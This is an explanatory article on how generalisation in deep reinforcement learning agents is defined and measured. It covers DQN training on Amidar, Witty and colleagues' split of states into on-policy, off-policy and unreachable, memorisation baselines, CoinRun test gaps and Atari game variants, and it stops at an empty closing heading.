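# Generalisation in deep reinforcement learning agents: what it means and how to measure it in on-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

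## How a Q-network learns, and why its training score does not show generalisation

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and a neural network chooses its actions from what it observes. Generalisation means acting well in situations that training did not cover. Researchers have usually scored agents in their training environment, often a video game. A high score there is ambiguous because the agent may have learned how the game works, or only one good route through it. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposes distinguishing these cases by placing a trained agent in states that its own play would not lead to and measuring how well it carries on.

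### Amidar and the basic terms

Their test game was Amidar, an Atari 2600 maze game. The player moves a gorilla along the lines of a grid, and each line segment changes colour the first time the gorilla covers it. According to Parker Brothers' console manual, *AMIDAR*, a vertical segment earns 1 point, a horizontal one earns 1 to 6 depending on its length, and colouring all four sides of a box earns 50. Five warriors patrol the first round and kill on contact. They are faster than the gorilla, so it can't outrun them, but they always turn at the nearest corner, so the player can predict their movements. One of them, the Tracer, keeps to the outer edge of the maze. Four times per life, the player can press a button that briefly turns the warriors into shadows the gorilla can pass through. Colouring the four corner boxes turns the warriors into chickens for a few seconds, worth 100 points each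 if caught. The player has three lives, and colouring the whole maze opens the next round. In the version Witty and colleagues gave their agents, the board has 88 segments, the gorilla always starts in the same place, the enemies follow a fixed timetable, and an episode ends when the gorilla touches an enemy.

A *state* is a complete description of the game at one moment, including where the gorilla and the enemies are and which segments are already coloured. An *action* is a move the agent can make, and the agents in this study had five. The *transition function*, $T(s,a,s')$, gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Amidar is deterministic, so each action in a given state leads to one next state with probability 1. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each step. Here it was 1 whenever the score rose and 0 otherwise, so completing a 50-point box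 earned the same reward as colouring a 1-point line. An *episode* is one run of the game from start to finish, and a *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time. The *return* from time $t$ adds up the rewards still to come, each weighted by how far off it is:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

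The *discount* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a reward counts for about 37 per cent as much as an equal reward that arrives a hundred steps earlier. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that Atari agents commonly learn to maximise the discounted return, while researchers judge them on the game score, which is an undiscounted sum.

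Two quantities measure how good a situation is for an agent that follows policy $\pi$:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,]$$

The *state value* $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The *action value* $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, even if $\pi$ would have chosen differently, and then follows $\pi$. $v^*$ and $q^*$ are the values under the best possible policy. An agent that knew $q^*$ exactly could play perfectly without planning ahead, by always taking the action with the highest value. Both state and action values are defined for every state of the game, including those the agent never visits, so we can ask how well a trained agent would do from a position it has never been in.

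### Training the network

Most games have far too many states to store a value for each one. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which replaces the table of values with a neural network that estimates action values from the screen. The network takes the four most recent frames as input, because a single frame would not show which way things are moving. Each frame is converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, feed a layer of 512 units, and the last layer has one output for each action. A single pass therefore estimates the value of every available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

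Nobody supplies the correct action values, so the training procedure has to construct its own targets. It relies on an identity that the best action values must satisfy, the Bellman equation:

$$q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the procedure computes the right-hand side from the network's own estimates and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference:

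$$\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's current weights and $\theta^-$ for an older copy. Suppose the network estimates the value of a step to the right in Amidar at 3.0. The step colours a segment, for a reward of 1, and the older copy's highest estimate in the new state is 2.5. The target is then $1 + 0.99 \times 2.5 = 3.475$, and the update moves the estimate up from 3.0 towards it. Researchers call this use of one estimate to correct another *bootstrapping*. It also spreads errors, because a network that overrates a state will come to overrate the states that lead there. The older copy makes learning more stable. Without it, each update would also shift the target, so Mnih and colleagues refreshed the copy only at intervals.

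The agent stores its transitions in a *replay buffer* and learns from small random batches of them, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and make poor training data. The buffer held the million most recent frames.

To discover anything, the agent also has to try actions that it does not currently rate highest. Mnih and colleagues had it act entirely at random at first, then lowered the share of random actions steadily to 10 per cent over the first million frames and kept it there for the rest of the 50-million-frame run (about 38 days of play). The mostly random phase takes up about 2 per cent of training, and newer experience soon replaces its data in the buffer. From then on, the network learns almost entirely from games in which the agent took the action it rated highest, apart from an occasional random one.

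A Q-network learns *off-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. The target contains a maximum over actions, so it describes an agent that always takes the action it rates highest. The data come from an agent that sometimes acts at random and, because of the buffer, from older versions of the network as well. An *on-policy* method learns about the same policy that gathers its data. Sarsa, an older algorithm, does this by replacing the maximum in the target with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. The term "off-policy state", defined in the next section, refers to where an agent is, not how it learned.

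### The claim of 2015

Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 49 Atari games, using the same architecture and training settings for all of them. DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement-learning results on 43 games. On 29 games, it scored more than 75 per cent of what a professional games tester scored after about two hours of practice on each game.

They presented these results as progress on a larger problem. They wrote that agents in complex settings must form efficient representations of what they sense and use them "to generalize past experience to new situations". They also claimed that DQN's representations generalise to data from policies other than its own. To support this claim, they gave the network screens from 30 minutes of human play and two hours of its own play in Space Invaders, recorded the activity of the last hidden layer, and drew it as a two-dimensional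 map in which similar patterns of activity lie close together. The points from human play and DQN's play formed similar structures, with overlapping clusters.

The map is not enough to support the claim. It shows that the network encodes many positions from human games much as it encodes positions from its own, but not that the agent would play well if it took over from one of them. The overlap also has a simpler explanation. As Mnih and colleagues noted, the agent often follows sequences of states similar to those in human play, so many of the human states were not very different from its own.

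### Why a held-out test set does not carry over

In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples. The standard way to measure generalisation is to set some examples aside, train on the rest and measure the error on the reserved ones. Both sets usually come from the same source, and the model does not affect which examples are in either.

A reinforcement-learning agent's actions determine which examples it learns from. Mnih and colleagues explain how this can make training unstable. If the agent rates moving left as the best action, most of its training data will come from the left-hand side, and if it then switches to preferring the right, the data will shift to that side too. Replay reduces these swings by mixing data from many past versions of the agent's policy, but it provides no data from regions that none of those versions entered.

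One could imitate the supervised check by reserving some of the recorded transitions and testing the network's value estimates on them. Witty and colleagues considered this and rejected it, because it tests only how well the network uses data the agent has already collected. If an Amidar agent had never left the right half of the maze, for example, every reserved transition would come from that half too. The network could pass the test despite having no data from the left half, and the test would miss the actual fault, which is poor exploration. An outside evaluator may also be unable to run the test, because they may have the agent and the game but no record of the training.

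Instead, researchers have mostly run the finished agent in the environment it trained in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this practice, standard on Atari, with the separate training and test sets of supervised learning. In *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a post announcing a game with separate training and test levels, OpenAI wrote that this practice "would be like testing on your training set".

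If a deterministic game has a fixed start and the agent always takes its best-rated action, it plays exactly the same game every time, so a hundred evaluation episodes give the same score a hundred times. Each of Amidar's 88 segments is either coloured or not, which gives $2^{88}$ combinations, about $3 \times 10^{26}$. Play cannot produce all of them, but a single pass over the board goes through at most 89. To reduce the repetition, Mnih and colleagues began each of their 30 evaluation games with a period of inaction that varied in length, and made 5 per cent of the actions random. These changes make the games differ, but the agent stays close to its usual route.

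### High scores from a list of button presses

An agent can score well in a deterministic game without looking at the screen. The same actions from the same starting state always produce the same outcome, so the agent can replay a recorded sequence of actions from one good game and get the same score.

Machado and colleagues measured the extent of this with an algorithm called the Brute, which some of them had built to exploit determinism. The Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of play it has tried and the rewards along each branch. It follows the best sequence found so far, but occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. It does not generalise at all, because it treats every history as a separate state and carries nothing it learns in one over to another, even if the two screens look the same. Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games,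 first in the ordinary deterministic emulator and then in a version with a 25 per cent chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | DQN, deterministic | Brute, random repeats | DQN, random repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 3,501 | 308 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 4,687 | 428 | 4,552 |
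| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,397 | 81 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 673 | 148 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders, but clearly less on the other three games. Memorising therefore doesn't guarantee a high score, but the results on Asterix and Space Invaders are enough to show that a high score does not by itself imply perception. In earlier work, under a different protocol, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

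The random repeats greatly reduced the Brute's scores but barely changed DQN's. Both algorithms learned from scratch in the altered emulator, so DQN's steady scores show only that a Q-network can learn to respond to the screen when a fixed list of presses will not work. The Amidar agents trained in a game where a fixed list would have worked, and this result does not show what a network learns in that case.

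Memorisation can still produce high scores in some current software. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the documentation for the current Atari releases, warns that agents could reach top scores by memorising actions and ignoring what they observe. Because versions of a game differ in how much randomness they add, readers of a published score need to know which version produced it. The foundation's *Amidar* page lists AmidarNoFrameskip-v4, which has no random repeats or random frame skipping, and ALE/Amidar-v5, which repeats the previous action a quarter of the time.

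Even a network that responds to the screen may play well only on screens like those it trained on. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default version of Space Invaders, then tested it without further training on a built-in variant in which the player's shields slide from side to side. It averaged 259 points, compared with 754 for a network trained from scratch on the variant. But moving shields change how the game works, so the gap reflects both unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar rules. Separating the two requires a test that keeps the rules fixed and changes only the agent's starting state.

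## Sorting states into on-policy, off-policy and unreachable

Witty and colleagues sort an environment's states by whether the trained agent, only some other player, or nobody could reach them from a normal start. In Amidar, a board the agent encounters on its usual route is on-policy. A board from a human's game, with a different corner of the maze coloured, is off-policy for that agent. An opening board with one distant segment already coloured is unreachable, because the gorilla has had no time to get there. The rules are the same in all three cases, and someone who understood the game could continue playing from any of them.

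### The partition

Let $S$ be the set of valid states, $S_0$ the set of start states, $\pi$ the trained agent's policy and $\Pi$ the set of all policies. Write $P_\pi(s)$ for the probability that an agent following $\pi$ from a normal start meets state $s$ during an episode. (Witty and colleagues do not say what period the probability covers, but an episode is the natural choice.) Given a small positive threshold $\alpha$, the groups are:

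$$S_{\text{on}} = \{s \in S : P_\pi(s) > \alpha\}$$

$$S_{\text{reachable}} = \{s \in S : P_{\pi'}(s) > \alpha \text{ for some } \pi' \in \Pi\}$$

$$S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on}} \qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$$

The backslash means "leaving out", so the off-policy states are the reachable ones that the agent's policy does not lead to. The threshold keeps very unlikely states out of the on-policy set. It makes no difference in Amidar, where an agent with a fixed policy reaches a given state either every time or never.

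Whether a reachable state is on-policy or off-policy depends on the agent. The human's board above would be on-policy for an agent that had learned the human's route. The unreachable set does not depend on $\pi$, so it is the same for every agent with the same start states.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, make a similar distinction without a threshold. They separate the states an agent visits under its policy from the rest, and ask how well it performs on other paths through the same environment. They alter the environment to force the agent off its route, but only onto paths that were possible before the change. In Witty and colleagues' terms, the agents end up in off-policy states.

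### Three definitions

Witty and colleagues define good performance separately for each group. They call it *repetition* in on-policy states, *interpolation* in off-policy states and *extrapolation* in unreachable states. A hat marks the network's estimate of a value, and $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small positive tolerances.

An agent has high repetition performance if, for every state $s$ in $S_{\text{on}}$,

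$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad \text{and} \quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

It has high interpolation performance if, for every state $s$ in $S_{\text{off}}$ and every action $a$,

$$|\hat q(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a)| < \delta \quad \text{and} \quad q^*(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) < \beta$$

High extrapolation performance requires this second pair of inequalities for every state in $S_{\text{unreachable}}$ and every action.

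The inequalities with $\delta$ require the network's estimate to be close to the discounted reward that the agent goes on to collect, and overestimates count the same as underestimates. The inequalities with $\beta$ require the agent to collect nearly as much reward as the best possible policy would. They have no absolute value because no policy can collect more than the best one.

An agent can meet either condition without the other. Suppose an Amidar agent always walks into an enemy after colouring three segments, and its network predicts exactly the reward for those three segments. The agent plays poorly even though its estimate is accurate. Another agent might play perfectly while its network predicts twice the reward it will get.

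Both tolerances are in units of return. In the Amidar experiments, where each scoring step earned a reward of 1, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would let the agent fall short by half a segment. Witty and colleagues set no values for $\alpha$, $\delta$ or $\beta$, and they allow researchers to substitute other measures, such as squared error. *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter workshop paper by Witty, Lee and colleagues, adds that the definitions assume an agent that outputs value estimates. If an agent outputs only actions, a tester can check how well it plays but has no value estimates to check for accuracy.

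The $\beta$ condition for interpolation and extrapolation uses $q$ instead of $v$. Because $q_\pi(s,a)$ takes the first action as given, the condition tests only how well the agent plays after a given first move. An agent could choose a disastrous move in state $s$ and still satisfy the condition there.

The accuracy condition closes this gap for a Q-network that takes its highest-rated action. Let $a^*$ be the best action in $s$. The agent's choice, $\pi(s)$, has an estimate at least as high as that of $a^*$, so

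$$v_\pi(s) > \hat q(s,\pi(s)) - \delta \ \geq\ \hat q(s,a^*) - \delta > q_\pi(s,a^*) - 2\delta > v^*(s) - \beta - 2\delta$$

An agent that meets both conditions in $s$ thus falls short of the best possible return from $s$ by less than $\beta + 2\delta$. A tester who measures only reward should let the agent choose its first move, or the test will miss bad first moves.

### A gridworld example

Witty and colleagues illustrate the partition with a small gridworld, where the agent moves from cell to cell. Every episode begins in the same cell. The agent has three actions (right, right and up, right and down) and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell. Since every action moves it to the right, it can never reach the upper-left or lower-left corner, or an area just behind a wall. These are still valid cells, and an agent placed in the upper-left corner could reach the goal.

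A smaller grid without the wall, with five rows and four columns, is enough to check the definitions by hand. The agent starts in row 3 of column 1, the goal is in row 3 of column 4, and the episode ends when the agent enters column 4. A diagonal move that would leave the grid becomes a move straight to the right. The trained agent goes straight along row 3.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
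|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | unreachable | unreachable | off-policy (goal out of range) | end |
| Row 2 | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy | end |
| Row 3 | start, on-policy | on-policy | on-policy | goal |
| Row 4 | unreachable | off-policy | off-policy | end |
| Row 5 | unreachable | unreachable | off-policy (goal out of range) | end |

With a discount of 0.99, the best possible value is about 0.98 in column 1, 0.99 in column 2 and 1 in column 3, except in the top and bottom cells of column 3, where it is 0 because the goal is too far away. In this example, $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05.

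Suppose the agent has learned always to move right. Along row 3 it plays perfectly, and if its estimates are accurate there too, it has high repetition performance. If it is placed in row 2 of column 2, it fails interpolation, because it moves right twice, ends next to the goal and collects no reward, although good play would have earned 0.99. Its estimates must also be wrong there. It rated "right" at least as high as "right and down", but under its policy those actions are worth 0 and 0.99, so at least one estimate is off by 0.495 or more. In row 2 of column 1, an unreachable cell, it also misses the goal and so fails extrapolation.

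A different agent might have learned to move towards the goal's row. If its value estimates are accurate, it meets all three definitions, including in the six unreachable cells. But both agents make the same three moves from the normal start and get the same score.

The top cell of column 3 shows why the definitions compare the agent with the best policy instead of requiring a fixed score. No agent collects anything from there, so a score of 0 doesn't indicate bad play. The accuracy condition still applies, so the network should predict a value close to 0.

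### A table that passes without generalising

Before deep learning, agents commonly stored action values in a table with one entry for each state-action pair. The small grid would need 60 entries. Updating one entry does not change the other 59, so the agent cannot apply what it learns in one grid cell to a similar one.

Suppose such an agent tries every action in every reachable cell many times, so that its estimates for those cells converge to the correct values. It has high repetition and high interpolation performance, however small $\delta$ and $\beta$ are. Yet, as Witty and colleagues argue, most people would not say that it generalises, because it has only looked up values it had already learned. Of the three definitions, only extrapolation matches that judgement. In row 1 of column 2, the table still holds its initial values, say 0 for every action. The correct value of "right and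 down" there is 0.99, so the accuracy condition fails. The agent has to pick among three tied actions, so it misses the goal two times in three.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) make the same argument more formally in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. A policy that is optimal in every reachable state is also optimal from any new starting state that is reachable, because every state that follows is reachable too. This holds even for a policy that has memorised every state, and they doubt that "generalisation" is the best word for this kind of success.

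Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use the word "generalisation" for this case. They trained table-based agents on a five-by-five grid, always starting from the same corner, then tested them from another. Some agents explored by occasionally acting at random, and others favoured actions they had rarely tried. Both types learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the agents that explored at random did worse and varied widely over 100 runs, while the others reliably took the best route. Jiang and colleagues conclude that better exploration of the training environment can produce better generalisation.

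That is correct under their definition, which compares test returns after equal amounts of training experience. Under Witty and colleagues' definitions, the new corner is a reachable state and the result is interpolation by agents that had filled in more of their tables. Weltevrede and colleagues also classify it as reachable. The disagreement is mostly about what "generalisation" means. The agents that explored more are more useful because they can start from more places, but a table gives them no way to act well in a cell they have never entered.

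The argument from tables is strongest in small environments. In Amidar, an agent can see only a tiny fraction of the possible boards during training, so one that played well in a wide and varied sample of off-policy boards would almost certainly be generalising to some extent. But the tester usually can't tell whether the agent has seen a particular board.

### Successes and failures in off-policy states

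If an agent fails in an off-policy state, its high training score overstates what it can do, whether or not it saw that state in training. An agent that saw the state either never learned the right response or later lost it, while one that had not seen it failed to work out the right response from similar states.

Success from an off-policy state is harder to interpret because these states are defined by the final policy, and the agent may have visited them earlier in training. Witty and colleagues warn that this matters most to evaluators without the training record, such as customers who buy a trained agent as a service. If the agent does well from an unreachable state, these evaluators at least know that it had not visited that exact state before.

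The chance that an agent has seen a given off-policy state varies between environments. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) compared states from the runs of six agents that control a simulated humanoid robot. On a two-dimensional map, the states of different agents hardly overlapped, even when the agents were trained with the same algorithm. One agent's states are therefore likely to be unfamiliar to another. However, the map covers only fully trained agents, so an agent may have seen another's states earlier in training.

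Failure in a state counts against an agent only if a good outcome was still possible from there. The $\beta$ condition accounts for this by comparing the agent with the best policy, but nobody knows the best policy's value in a game like Amidar. Lan and colleagues test agents only in "controllable" states, which lie on some high-return run with a set number of steps still to go, so a good outcome was still possible.

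Training on more reachable states can also help in unreachable ones. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent trained from 40 starting states and tested on two sets of 40 new ones. One set was reachable. The other was unreachable because it kept the same positions and goals but used a layout absent from training. Agents with more varied data in their replay buffers did better on both sets. Wide experience can therefore improve a network's extrapolation, which is impossible for a table, as well as help an agent pass the interpolation test by memory.

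### Hard cases

*Adding start states.* Suppose someone starts half of the trained grid agent's episodes in the top-left cell. That cell changes from unreachable to on-policy, and the cell to its right becomes reachable, even though the agent has not changed and never saw either cell in training. To keep the labels meaningful, a tester should define $S_0$ as the set of start states used in training and report it with the result.

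The same issue arises in environments with many levels. Weltevrede and colleagues show that if the agent's observation includes everything about a level that affects rewards and transitions, the level can be treated as part of the starting state. Adding levels to the training set therefore widens $S_0$. In their Four Rooms environment, the agent walks through doorways to a goal. No action moves a doorway or the goal, so a test level is reachable only if its doorways and goal match those of one of the 200 training levels. Finding something that no action can change is a good way to prove a state unreachable in other environments too. In Amidar, for example, the player cannot permanently remove an enemy, so every state with only four enemies is unreachable.

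Randomness makes more states reachable, and how many depends on $\alpha$. Suppose that at each step in the small grid there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent lands in a random one of the 20 cells. The chance of visiting the top-left cell in a given episode is then about 0.0015, so the cell is unreachable if $\alpha$ is 0.01 but reachable if $\alpha$ is 0.001. The agent would still visit the cell in about 150 of 100,000 training episodes, so calling it "unreachable" at $\alpha = 0.01$ would be misleading. The label supports the claim that the agent has not seen a state only if $\alpha$ is far smaller than one divided by the number of training episodes.

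Setting the threshold to zero avoids that problem. Weltevrede and colleagues do this, and so do Witty and colleagues in a conference poster that describes the three groups without $\alpha$. But if random events can lead to any state, a zero threshold makes every state reachable and leaves none for testing extrapolation. In an environment with continuous positions, the chance of reaching any exact state may be zero, so Weltevrede and colleagues count a state as reachable if some sequence of actions can get arbitrarily close to it.

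A positive threshold can classify too many states as unreachable when the starting states vary widely. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) trains an agent to water eight plants placed at random on a ten-by-ten grid in each episode. Even if the plants are interchangeable, there are about 186 billion ways to place them, and the agent cannot move them. No policy can therefore reach any particular state with a probability above about 1 in 186 billion. Under any ordinary $\alpha$, every state would be unreachable, including those the agent meets in training. A tester here has to group similar states before applying the threshold.

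Mohammedalamen and Bowling also compare Witty and colleagues' extrapolation with their own measure of faulty generalisation, which concerns areas where the agent receives no information about rewards. The agent walks through these areas during training, so their states are reachable in the sense used here, and only the rewards are unseen.

An agent that starts in an unreachable state may soon enter a reachable one. In the small grid, this happens after one or two moves. The table-based agent could make one lucky move from row 1 of column 2 and then follow its memorised values to the goal. In Amidar, if the tester colours a segment in advance and the gorilla later covers it anyway, the board may come to match one from ordinary play. If the tester removes an enemy, the enemy never returns, so every state in the episode is unreachable and a good score is better evidence of extrapolation. Weltevrede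 and colleagues exclude environments where agents can pass from unreachable to reachable states, but a tester who uses the partition more generally should check whether this can happen.

*Checking every state.* Each definition applies to every state in its group, so one failure refutes it, but outside small environments no practical number of successes can prove it. If an agent passes in 300 randomly drawn states, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it would fail in fewer than about 1 per cent of states drawn in the same way. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, note that showing that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$ takes at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes. After 300,000 training episodes, one of their agents, which had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of a few thousand episodes would probably not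 have included a fall.

On-policy states have natural frequencies because the agent visits some more often than others. Unreachable states never occur in normal play, so the tester has to choose how often to sample each kind, and the reported success rate in these states depends on that choice.

Witty and colleagues include only valid states in $S$, those for which the transition function is defined, meaning that the rules determine what can happen next. This excludes random pixels. A Q-network can accept any four greyscale images of the right size, but almost none of them show a possible position in Amidar. Poor play on images that don't show a possible position does not count as a failure to extrapolate.

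Which states belong in $S$ also depends on the claim. A claim that an agent generalises across Amidar requires a transition function that covers such things as the positions of the player and the enemies. A claim that it generalises across all Atari games requires one that also covers the position of the paddle in Breakout. If a tester changes the rules themselves, Witty and colleagues call it a test of transfer learning, which means reusing old learning in a new task. The Space Invaders variant with sliding shields is one such test, because the same position can lead to a different next state.

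## Choosing between competing definitions of generalisation

Researchers do not agree on what an agent must do to count as generalising. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that different subfields study different aspects of generalisation and calls for a common standard. Most definitions differ in whether the tester changes the start state, the level or the rules between training and testing. Some involve no change, such as Korkmaz's "base generalisation", which is the difference in return between two policies in the same environment after equal amounts of training.

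An agent can therefore meet one definition of generalisation and fail another, as in Witty and colleagues' first example. They start an Amidar agent in its usual position, but with one line segment already coloured. The board is no further from completion than usual, yet the agent collects only about a tenth of its usual reward.

### Held-out contexts

The most common approach is to test an agent in levels or task variants that it did not train on, and *Before We Adapt* (2026) still describes this as the usual method. A variant's *context* is whatever is fixed at the start of an episode and distinguishes it from other variants, such as the random seed that generates a game level. In a medical example from Kirk and colleagues, each patient is a context, because patients react differently to the same treatment.

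The formal model is the *contextual Markov decision process*, or contextual decision process for short. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of an environment, made up of its states, actions, transition function and rewards.) Its full state is a pair $(s,c)$, where $c$ is the context and $s$ is everything that can change during play. The context may affect the start state, the transitions, the rewards and what the agent sees, but it stays the same throughout an episode:

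$$T\big((s,c),a,(s',c')\big) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } c' \neq c$$

The tester divides the contexts into a training set and a test set and gives the agent no further training on the test set. If $R(\pi, C)$ is the agent's average return over the contexts in $C$, the *generalisation gap* is

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

When the training and test sets are identical, as in ordinary Atari scoring, the generalisation gap is always zero. Kirk and colleagues deliberately exclude generalisation to new states within a single environment from their survey.

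They also warn against relying on the generalisation gap alone, because an agent that acts at random will have a gap near zero, and the test contexts may be easier or harder than the training ones. They recommend the test return as the main measure. The gap can break ties, or help a user who needs assurance that performance will not fall much after deployment.

OpenAI built the platform game CoinRun for this kind of test. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The episode ends if the character hits an obstacle or takes more than 1,000 steps. The coin is the only reward, so the average score amounts to the percentage of levels solved. A seed fully determines each level, and there are $2^{32}$ (about four billion) seeds.

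The researchers trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, from which each agent saw about two million different levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps and was tested on levels from the same generator. Some used the three-layer convolutional network from the 2015 DQN work, and others used a deeper network called IMPALA-CNN. All of them learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly, so these results do not come from Q-networks. The table gives averages over five repetitions, each with new training levels.

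| Training levels | Small network: training | Test | Gap | Deeper network: training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

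With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. Training on more levels narrowed this gap, but the gap can mislead. The small network's gap shrank by 31 points between 100 and 16,000 levels, and about a third of that came from a worse training score. Ranking by gap would also put the small network trained on 16,000 levels (1.66 points) ahead of the deeper one trained on 4,000 (1.83 points), even though the deeper one solved 96 per cent of new levels and the small one 88 per cent. The test score is the better basis for choosing between them.

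CoinRun measures generalisation within one distribution, because its training and test levels come from the same generator. Even then, the gap between training and test performance is typically large when there are few training contexts, according to *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Other protocols also test outside the training range. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) tests agents in 20 training contexts, 20 new ones from the same range and 20 from outside it. It runs ten episodes in each context and averages each set separately, which is good practice because a single average could hide a sharp drop in performance outside the training range.

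### Built-in variants of Atari games

Farebrother and colleagues use the variants built into Atari games as held-out contexts. There are 414 of these variants across 48 games. The original designers made them to entertain people, so no experimenter chose them with a result in mind. Farebrother and colleagues consider this approach more comprehensive than that of Witty and colleagues, who alter a single game.

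The Space Invaders test with sliding shields was one of nine across four games. In each test, an agent trained for 50 million frames on the default version of a game played a variant, and its score was compared with that of a DQN trained from scratch on the variant. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. One variant looks exactly like the default, but some cars speed up and slow down. The agent scored about 31 in the default game but 15.8 in this variant, where the DQN trained from scratch scored 29.9.

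On another Freeway variant, with buses, more traffic and higher speeds, the agent's score fell by about 31 points to 0.2. Most of that drop reflects a harder game, since the network trained from scratch scored only 4.8. Even that score is not a firm ceiling, because the agent reached 5.8 on this variant when Farebrother and colleagues added two standard remedies for overfitting to the default training.

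The variants of Hero, a game about rescuing trapped miners, start the player at a later level. The agent could reach level 3 or 4 in the default game. When it started at level 5, it scored 82 points, while networks trained from scratch averaged 1,425, though their scores varied widely between runs. If the variant changes only the starting level, a better player could reach the same state from the normal start. The state is then off-policy in Witty and colleagues' terms, and the agent has failed at interpolation. The Freeway variants change how the traffic behaves, which Witty and colleagues would call transfer, so an average over Atari variants mixes different kinds of failure.

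### New states or new rules

Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, want to keep these kinds apart. For them, generalisation means finding a policy that works in all states of a single environment, including those absent from training. They distinguish this from two problems that involve several environments $M$ with different transitions or rewards. Writing $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, the three aims are:

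- ordinary generalisation: $\max_\pi J_M(\pi)$ for one fixed $M$, from all of its states
- robustness: $\max_\pi \min_M J_M(\pi)$, the best worst case
- domain generalisation: $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_M[J_M(\pi)]$, the best average

Bertoin and Rachelson treat all levels of a game as the same environment, because the levels share the same rules and differ only in which part of the state space they show. Under this definition, CoinRun tests ordinary generalisation, while a Freeway variant with faster cars belongs to one of the other two problems, which they consider much harder.

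The boundary depends partly on how one describes the environment. A contextual decision process is a single decision process whose state includes the context. If the context records how the cars behave, the two versions of Freeway become two regions of one larger environment with a single transition function. Both descriptions are mathematically valid, but the Amidar and Freeway examples differ in practice. A coloured segment in Amidar is visible on the screen and behaves like the segments the agent coloured in training. The first frames of Freeway don't show that the cars will change speed, and the agent never saw them do so in training.

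The terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" cause further confusion. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses "interpolation" for test environments whose parameters are similar to those in training, and "extrapolation" for those whose parameters are different. Suppose an Amidar agent trains with three or five enemies and is tested with four. Packer and colleagues would call this interpolation, because four lies between the training values, but Witty and colleagues would call it extrapolation, because no action adds or removes an enemy. Testers who use either word should say which meaning they intend.

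### When training leaves the agent uncertain

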